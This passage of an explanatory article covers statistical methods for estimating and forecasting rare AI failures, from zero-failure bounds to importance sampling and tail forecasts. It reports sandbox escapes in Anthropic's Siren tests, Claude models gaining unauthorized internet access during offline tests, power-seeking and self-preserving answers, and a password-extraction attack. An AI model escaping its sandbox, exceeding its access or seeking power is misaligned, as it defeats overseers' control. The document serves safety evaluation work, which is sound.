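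The 59-prompt bound is valid but often pessimistic, because the lowest of 59 scores lies on average near the 1.7th percentile and may be far below the 5th. More prompts allow a more precise estimate. With 93 prompts, the evaluator can use the second-lowest score as the 95% bound. With 1,000, the true 5th percentile lies between roughly the 37th and 64th lowest scores 95% of the time. The gap between those two scores depends on the system, so a pilot test can help the evaluator judge what precision to promise.

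A tail average has no bound of this kind unless the scores have a known worst value. On a scale from 0 to 100, an unseen prompt can't score below zero, which limits how much it could lower the average. Financial losses may have no such limit. In a test of 59 prompts, the worst 5% is about three results, and a single loss that didn't occur in the test could be larger than all three combined.

Some researchers also estimate the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme results become rarer as they get worse, which takes even more data. Zhou compared the toxicity of text from a small Qwen model with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts per version, the estimates of a standard shape parameter differed by 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

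The pilot was much too small because it used only the worst 5% of the results, or 100 per version. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes at least 1,570 results in the tail, or 31,400 prompts per version. Zhou's test also required that the two confidence intervals not overlap, and in simulations it reached 80% power only for differences of about 0.15.

### Repeated runs and related prompts

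So far we have assumed that every run is independent, but evaluators often run the same prompt several times. If a model tends to fail the same prompts, repeated runs provide less information than the same number of new prompts would.

For a mean score or failure rate, survey statisticians adjust for this with the correlation between two runs on the same prompt, ρ. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If each prompt gets m runs:

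effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten runs on each of 2,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 5.5, so the 20,000 runs are equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones. As a rough guide, if no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.08%, compared with 0.015% for 20,000 independent runs.

Model A succeeded 90% of the time on every prompt, so the correlation is zero and each repeated run counts as much as a run on a new prompt. For the all-or-nothing model B, the correlation is 1, and 20,000 runs would give only as much information as 2,000. The difference matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Ten runs on each of 2,000 prompts have an 18% chance of finding a failure, while one run on each of 20,000 prompts has an 86% chance.

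New prompts usually cost more than repeated runs, especially if experts write them. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. If writing a prompt costs w times as much as running it once, the best number of runs per prompt for estimating the mean is √(w(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if writing a prompt costs $9, each run costs $1, and the correlation ρ is 0.5, the best number is three. A budget of $12,000 then pays for 1,000 prompts with three runs each, which estimate the mean as precisely as 1,500 independent runs would. The same budget would give the equivalent of 1,200 independent runs with one run per prompt, and about 1,150 with ten.

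Estimating the failure probability of one dangerous prompt requires running that prompt many times. A thousand runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% for that prompt, and testing other prompts, however many, cannot replace those runs.

Different prompts can also be related to each other. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios but only 26 kinds of sandbox. When Anthropic combined several safeguards, the rate on the most serious measure, using outside resources without a reasonable justification, was 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

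If each of the five models had 1,700 independent clean runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.18%. But the runs may not be independent, because about 65 scenarios share each kind of sandbox. With a correlation of just 0.05 between scenarios in the same kind of sandbox, 1,700 runs would give only as much information as about 400 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 0.7%. If a model's behavior depended entirely on the kind of sandbox, the test would amount to 26 independent runs, and the bound would be 11%. The true correlation is probably far lower than that.

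A test with no failures can't reveal the correlation because every run has the same result, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other data. For Siren, the evaluator could use the runs without the added safeguards, in which Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, and check whether a few sandboxes accounted for most of those failures. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) likewise uses earlier results to plan the precision of a new evaluation. But an estimate from common failures may not apply to rare ones, so it would be prudent to calculate the bound for several plausible correlations.

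Increasing the standard error to account for related questions doesn't fully correct the confidence intervals on small tests. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals with this usual adjustment still missed the true value too often. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

### What safety engineers concluded about testing

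*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars, calculating how far they would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

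Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that regulators would need other evidence and rules that could change as experience accumulated.

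Aviation has a harder target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate would take three billion hours without such an error. One airplane would have to fly for about 340,000 years, and 10,000 airplanes for 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not confirm failure rates anywhere near this low in a practical amount of time.

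An alternative is redundancy, which relies on programs failing independently. If two programs each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, a system that fails only when both do would fail once in 100 million runs. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that verifying independence to the required precision takes as much testing as verifying the low failure rate directly. Independence is also doubtful for language models, which can share a weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 models failed the same prompt variant.

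Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to show that a program that has run for some period without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failing, if the evaluator started without strong beliefs about its reliability. For pass/fail tests with a uniform prior, the chance that n clean runs will be followed by another n clean runs is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For 1,000 runs, that is 1,001/2,001, or just over one half.

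To be confident of a billion hours after testing for a thousand, one would therefore have to be almost that confident before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered other possible sources of confidence, including experience with similar programs, the quality of the development process and mathematical proofs. They doubted that these, even combined, could justify claims of extreme reliability for complex software, and argued for designing systems that don't need their software to be that reliable.

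Some safety-critical targets are less strict. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, each level sets a range for the probability of a dangerous failure on demand. The table uses the upper end of each range.

| Target | Failure limit | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
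| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1, on demand | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2, on demand | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3, on demand | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4, on demand | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| SIL 4, continuous operation | 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours |
| Aviation, catastrophic error | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as one in 100,000, the lower end of the on-demand range. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 clean tests. Meeting any of these numbers in a test would not be enough to comply with the standard, which also regulates how engineers design, document and maintain the equipment.

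For an AI system, a run is similar to a demand, so tests at the scale of the first four rows are often feasible. At $1 per run, 30,000 runs cost $30,000. At $100 for a long agent task, they cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford for a few important failures but not for every version of every product. Three billion short answers at one cent each would cost $30 million, but writing enough independent prompts and judging the answers would be greater obstacles than the cost. A judge that wrongly reported one failure per million runs would raise 3,000 false alarms. Some methods need fewer runs but rely on further assumptions.

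AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers, because users run a popular system an enormous number of times. At a million runs a day, 30,000 runs take 43 minutes. Usage records can therefore reveal failures that no affordable test would find, but only after users have encountered them and only if someone looks in the right place.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that search can be. It examines cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed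 those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The failure rate should be calculated over the runs in which the model had internet access and a reason to attack something, and there were certainly far fewer than 481 million of those. The search deliberately included many kinds of transcripts in which an agent had no opportunity to reach an outside system, so dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless rate of less than one in 100 million. The same applies to any bound in this section, so 30,000 clean runs count toward a limit of one in 10,000 only if the failure could have happened in each of them.

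## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Ordinary runs are an inefficient way to measure a rare failure because nearly all of them produce harmless replies. Importance sampling can require far fewer runs. The evaluator draws replies from a second model that fails much more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

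Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x to the prompt, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 if not. The evaluator draws k replies from the second model and calculates:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The reply's weight is p(x)/q(x). If the second model gives a particular harmful reply 400 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as 1/400 of a failure.

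For example, suppose only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Original model | Second model | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 99.89% | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful reply X | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 |
| Harmful reply Y | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 |

If ten draws from the second model give five refusals, four X's and one Y, the estimate is (4 × 0.0025 + 0.001)/10, or 0.11%, which matches the true failure probability. Another ten draws might include two X's and two Y's, for an estimate of 0.07%. The standard error with ten draws is about 0.037 percentage points, and matching that precision with the original model would take about 7,900 runs. Ten runs of the original model would have only a 1% chance of producing any harmful reply.

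The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out. Each draw produces reply x with probability q(x) and adds h(x) × p(x)/q(x), so the average contribution of x is h(x) × p(x). Summing over all replies gives the original model's failure probability. This works for any second model whose q(x) is above zero for every harmful reply the original model could give (the support condition). If the second model could never produce X, the estimate would average 0.01% however many replies the evaluator drew.

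### How an estimate can look precise and be wrong

Meeting the support condition isn't enough in practice. Suppose a different second model gives X only 0.01% of the time and Y 49.99% of the time. The weight of X is now 10, and the weight of Y is 0.0002.

An evaluator who draws 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing X. In that case, about half of the replies will be harmful, all of them Y's, and the estimate will be about 0.01%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.0006 percentage points, even though the true rate is 11 times higher. If X appears once, the estimate jumps to about 1%, which is nine times too high. Averaging the estimates from many such studies would give the correct rate, but the evaluator has run only one study.

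*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and recommends using a second model that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor. This is hard to achieve when there are countless ways to word a harmful reply.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the average of the logarithm of r(x)/q(x) over the original model's failures. Here r(x) is the share of those failures that are reply x. With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. The paper also shows that the standard error calculated from the draws can't be trusted to reveal the problem. In one example, it stayed small while the estimate was far off.

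Other checks use the weights themselves. One is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 4.7 for the four X's and one Y in the first example. In the second, it is about 1 after a single X appears among 500 Y's, a clear sign that one reply determines the result. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking that the largest weight is a small share of the total, such as 1%. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and warns the user when the curve's shape parameter, which measures how heavy the tail is, exceeds 0.7. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) still uses that limit.

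None of these checks can detect a large weight that the evaluator hasn't drawn yet. If the sample contains 500 Y's and no X, the effective sample size is 500, so the estimate looks reliable even though X's large weight is missing. It is safer to compare the method with ordinary sampling on prompts where failures are common enough to observe.

### Harmful replies from five open models

Angell and colleagues made that comparison using the 10,000 ordinary replies per request from their test of 313 harmful requests. The judge was a small language model trained to grade such replies from 0 to 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above.

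| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one run using the most likely words | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then tried to recover each request's failure probability from far fewer replies. The second model was a version of the model under test, altered to be more willing to answer harmful requests. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also makes the weights more uneven, because it moves the model further from the original. The researchers therefore compared many versions on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that should give the most precise estimates.

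With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary runs. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the researchers report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 draws. The method also worked for two milder failures, flattering the user and making up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions. For both, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

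The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary runs can barely measure them. If a request produces ten harmful replies in 10,000 runs, the exact 95% interval for its failure probability is 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true probability is one in 10,000, those runs have a 37% chance of producing no harmful reply, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful replies. Some estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. Nobody could check that estimate with ordinary runs, and a second model that missed the most likely kind of failure would also produce a very low estimate.

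### A less favorable test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared Angell's method with one of their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five repetitions, the estimates from Angell's method were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the effective sample sizes were between 1 and 6.

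The new method had no clear advantage over ordinary sampling here either, perhaps partly because of the setup. Its estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The second model hardly made failures more common, since only 0.4% to 2.3% of its samples were harmful, compared with 0.25% to 3.8% for the original model. The failures were also frequent enough for ordinary sampling to measure.

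Liu and colleagues' other test is more worrying. It used a small story-writing model that continued one prompt with toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. They applied Angell's method 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time. The method made 45% of the samples toxic, and the effective sample size was 747, which would suggest an error of around 4%. But the standard deviation of the estimates was 3.7 in 100,000, which is three times the true probability and higher than the 2.9 in 100,000 expected from ordinary sampling. The test covers one small model and comes from the developers of a rival method, but it shows that the weights can suggest a small error when the estimates are poor.

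### Reaching a rare failure in stages

The alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It starts many replies, pauses them partway, and puts more of the remaining computation into those that seem to be heading toward a failure.

Suppose there are 100 half-written replies, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look dangerous. The evaluator replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2%, or 0.04% each. Fifty replies drawn from the other 98 share the remaining 98%. If five of the dangerous copies end in harm and no other reply does, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator is bad at spotting dangerous replies, but it will then be no more precise than ordinary sampling and may be less precise. On the toxic story, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

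Weighted ensemble sampling showed a bigger advantage when the definition of harm changed. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity on another story prompt and reused the old samples. The estimate from Angell's method was 58% too low, because its second model had concentrated on text that met the original, stricter definition. The three versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used the model's internal activations were off by about 2% or less.

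Subset simulation uses a similar idea, and engineers have applied it to structural failures for more than two decades. It splits a rare event into stages. If one in ten cases passes each of six stages, one in a million passes all six, and each one-in-ten rate is easy to measure. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that defining the stages normally requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails, which people seldom have for language models. It tries to learn the stages automatically.

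### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied a different kind of rare failure. They wanted to know how often a model that always outputs its most likely next token would produce one particular token in response to a random prompt.

The models had only one, two or four layers, and the prompts were random strings such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion prompts of each type to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never find the chosen token.

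"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare target token. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the token more likely. Activation extrapolation doesn't search for such prompts. In its better version, the evaluator splits the model's internal activations on each prompt into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 prompts into 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent.

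Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A failure that occurs only after a secret password would be hard to find for the same reason.

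The comparison also gave too much credit to methods that produced estimates of zero. There were many such estimates, and the scoring rule couldn't handle them, so the researchers first adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a rule that accepts zeros and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. It also introduced a method that reaches the target in stages, working with the model's activations rather than its prompts.

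The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. The new method did better or roughly tied when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. For example, under the rule Wu and Hilton used, the penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high. A safety evaluator would usually prefer the older method, but its estimates are not upper confidence bounds, and any one of them may still be too low.

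### Who can use these methods

To calculate a weight, the evaluator needs the probability the original model gives to each token of a reply. Developers have these figures, but outside testers of a commercial model often don't. The method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to build the altered version. Outside testers can apply it to open models or ask the developer to run it.

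*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic method that needs only the model's text. It cuts a reply at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how extreme it is. It repeats this many thousands of times. The researchers used the method to find unusually difficult prose from a model trained on children's stories. Using roughly as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, it found texts orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did. Some estimates for the rarest texts were still changing as the process went on, and the researchers trust only their order of magnitude.

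The method also needs a graded score, such as reading level. A pass/fail judge would give every harmless reply the same score, so the scores wouldn't show which replies were close to a failure.

### Long agent tasks

The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up. If the original model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the second model does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. In real text some ratios are above 1 and others below, but the spread of the weights still grows with length.

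By the e^D rule, this quickly becomes impractical as outputs get longer. If each token adds 0.05 to D, a 100-token reply needs about 150 draws, but a 1,000-token reply needs about 5 × 10²¹. An agent's record of a long task can be much longer than that. Steps taken by the original model have a ratio of 1, so the evaluator could reduce D by using the second model for only part of the task, but would have to know which part matters.

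Angell and colleagues propose multiplying the weights across the turns of a conversation with a simulated user. The user's messages would not affect the weight, since they are equally likely after the same preceding conversation whichever model is replying. But the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so there is no evidence yet that the method works for agents.

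### One prompt at a time

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

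Ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. The researchers ran 100 of the requests 100 times each in the original wording and in the wording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in the original wording and 61% in the other. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. An evaluator who reports a failure probability for a request should therefore test several wordings of it. Prompts that nobody has tested will need a separate forecasting method.

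## Forecasting failures at deployment volume

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model give a harmful reply half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these prompts. A million different prompts in deployment will include about ten, which will produce about five harmful replies if each is run once. If the test included none of these prompts, rerunning the same test prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

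The expected number of failures is the sum of every prompt's failure probability, so a few very bad prompts can outweigh all the others. If each of the other 999,990 prompts fails once in a billion runs, they add only 0.001 failures to the five. The risk can also be spread evenly across prompts. If every prompt fails once in 100,000 runs, no prompt stands out, but a million runs will still produce about ten failures. To forecast either kind of risk, the evaluator needs to know how failure probabilities vary across prompts, including prompts worse than any in the test.

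### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century or less of records. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) describes extrapolating extreme quantiles as the most common way to assess tail risk.

The average of many independent values tends toward a bell curve. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the maximum, which under fairly general conditions tends toward one of three families of distributions. The Weibull family applies when values have a fixed upper limit, like exam scores. The Fréchet family applies to heavy tails, like personal wealth, where the next record can be many times the last one. The Gumbel family lies between these two and covers tails that thin out quickly, including the tail of the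 bell curve.

In the simplest Gumbel-type tail, the share of prompts above a given score shrinks by the same factor each time that score rises by one point. If one prompt in 100 scores above 3 and one in 1,000 scores above 4, then one in 10,000 should score above 5. On a graph of the logarithm of the share against the score, this tail is a straight line, so an evaluator can extend it beyond the data.

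### Fitting a line to the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such a line to forecast failures of Anthropic's models. They begin by estimating the failure probability p of each test prompt, which carries information even if the model never fails in the test. They convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

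The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million to −1.4 for 2% and 0.4 for 50%. Because the score has no upper or lower limit, any value on the extended line converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest failure probabilities are 2%, 0.9%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.15%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.08% and 0.07%. The next step is to estimate how rare each score is. A standard estimate is that a share 1/1,001 of all prompts would reach the highest score, 2/1,001 the second highest, and so on. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points then gives:

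log(share of prompts above the score) = −3.61 × score − 11.82

To forecast the worst of a million prompts, the evaluator finds the score that one prompt in a million exceeds. The logarithm of one in a million is −13.82, which the line reaches at a score of 0.55. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−score)) gives a failure probability of 56%, although no prompt in the test failed more than 2% of the time.

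Extending the line assumes a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by a constant, here 0.53. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with language model training, where average loss falls in a similarly regular way as computation increases. The analogy makes it plausible that the line stays straight, but this has to be checked against data.

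The forecast for a million prompts is sensitive to the highest score. It would be 44% if the worst prompt had a failure probability of 1% instead of 2%, and 73% if that probability were 4%. Measuring these probabilities by repeated runs also takes a lot of compute. With 10,000 runs, a prompt that fails 0.07% of the time produces about seven failures, and running every prompt that many times would take ten million runs. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten worst, or using importance sampling.

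### Three things to forecast

The worst-prompt forecast predicts the highest failure probability among n prompts. It is the relevant forecast if users can find and share a prompt that triggers the failure.

Another target is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives about two prompts in a million. An operator could use this share to estimate how many users will send a prompt on which the model fails more than half the time.

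The third target is the chance of any failure when the model runs once on each of n prompts:

chance of any failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues calculate it by simulating deployments, with the test results for ordinary prompts and the line for the rarest ones. If the line in the example held for all prompts, the forecasts would be:

| Prompts, one run each | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Chance of any failure |
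| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 34% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | More than 99.9% |

A million runs would produce about 100 failures, and roughly 63 of them would come from the 0.1% of prompts most likely to fail. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one of those prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models Anthropic developed them from. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal.

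| Worst-prompt forecasts | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to a factor of about 20 with 1,000.

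The average absolute error was less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. They were tiny partly because "failure" in this test meant producing one exact harmful sentence. The chance of that sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without repeated runs, but it doesn't include the chance of giving the same information in any other way.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what an evaluator would want to know, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a reply contained a key piece of harmful information. The worst-prompt forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of about three when assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but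 above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted the change 75% of the time.

The line outperformed the baseline most when forecasting the share of prompts above a threshold. In a version of the main setting that used the probability of a single key word, the line's forecasts of this share were off by a factor of about six, and the baseline's by a factor of several thousand. Forecasts of the chance of any failure, made from 1,000 prompts, were off by an average of about 1.3 powers of ten for the line and 2.5 for the baseline.

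Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions from a company deploying Claude 3.5 Sonnet could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the probability under the worst instructions were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had produced a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

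None of these tests reached the scale of a popular product. The largest worst-prompt forecast covered 90,000 prompts, while Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, mentions billions of queries a day. It compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, so predictions based only on the water above it would be wrong. Forecasts for a billion prompts could likewise fail if the trend changes beyond the range tested.

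### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

Even a perfectly accurate line would often underestimate the worst failure probability in deployment. The forecast for n prompts is the level that one prompt in n exceeds on average. The chance that all n prompts stay below it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n, so the worst prompt would exceed the forecast about 63% of the time. For 95% confidence that no prompt exceeds the stated level, the evaluator should read the line at about 20 times the deployment volume. In the example, this raises the figure for a million prompts from 56% to 78%, before allowing for any error in the line.

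The line in Jones and colleagues' main test was too low only 34% of the time, so it must have tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but such a score is on average rarer, closer to one in 1,800 on the graph's logarithmic scale, so the line climbs too steeply. This makes forecasts cautious, but by an amount that varies with the number of scores and the length of the extrapolation, so it is not a reliable safety margin.

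Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on 11 open models, using 85,601 toxic messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. They recorded the probability that each reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was typically between five and 246 times the forecast. The errors showed no consistent trend with model size. The 44-prompt test is very small, and an offensive first word is a narrow kind of failure. However, the messages came from real users, whereas a language model wrote the prompts for Jones and colleagues.

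A forecast can miss badly when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text that a search algorithm had optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, in which case the line describes only the milder attacks. A set of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of including at least one. Forecasts can also be too high if the scores have a ceiling, because the line continues past it. The researchers found signs of this in three of four other measures on ChatGPT conversations, including the length of replies.

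Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the line predicts its worst failures more accurately. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error of a small Qwen model by a factor of about 60. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. Only someone who can train the model can use this approach, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model's risk scores may fall without the model becoming safer. They recommend checking the result with measurements that the training didn't use.

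### Predicting unseen wordings without a line

Angell and colleagues made a different kind of forecast from the failure probabilities they had estimated for their reworded harmful requests. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and treated the rest as unseen prompts in use. If F is the share of test prompts whose failure probability is at or below a threshold, then for n unseen prompts:

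chance that the worst exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 new prompts does too. The forecasts matched results on unseen prompts well at different thresholds.

This is encouraging evidence that a modest test can describe a larger set, but the random split made the task easier by putting some wordings of almost every request in the test set and others among the unseen prompts. A harder test would hold out all 25 wordings of a request. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than what the test contained. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of prompts.

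Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, so that the forecasts would cover any reply the judge labels harmful instead of one fixed sentence. The line would then extrapolate from these estimates beyond the test data.

### How hard it is to measure the shape of a tail

A straight line assumes a particular tail shape. Zhou examined whether evaluators can measure that shape from their data, using the tail index, written ξ. It appears in the standard formula for results above a high threshold:

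share of tail results more than y above the threshold = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. An index of zero means an exponential tail, a positive one means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that the results have an upper limit. With σ = 1, about one in 22,000 tail results exceeds the threshold by more than 10 if ξ is zero, compared with about one in 120 if ξ is 0.28.

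The false difference in Zhou's 2,000-prompt pilot, which almost disappeared with more prompts, was also 0.28. Zhou was testing whether the tail index distinguishes models with the same mean and tail average. The main study gave 30,000 prompts to each of four open models and used software that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

Five checks had to succeed before Zhou would compare the tail indexes of two models:

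| Check | Requirement | False result it caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal means | The whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a narrow range around zero | None |
| Equal tail averages | The same for the worst tenth of results, with a range twice as wide | None |
| Enough tail data | At least 500 results above the threshold for each model, and more to detect small differences | The 0.28 difference in the pilot |
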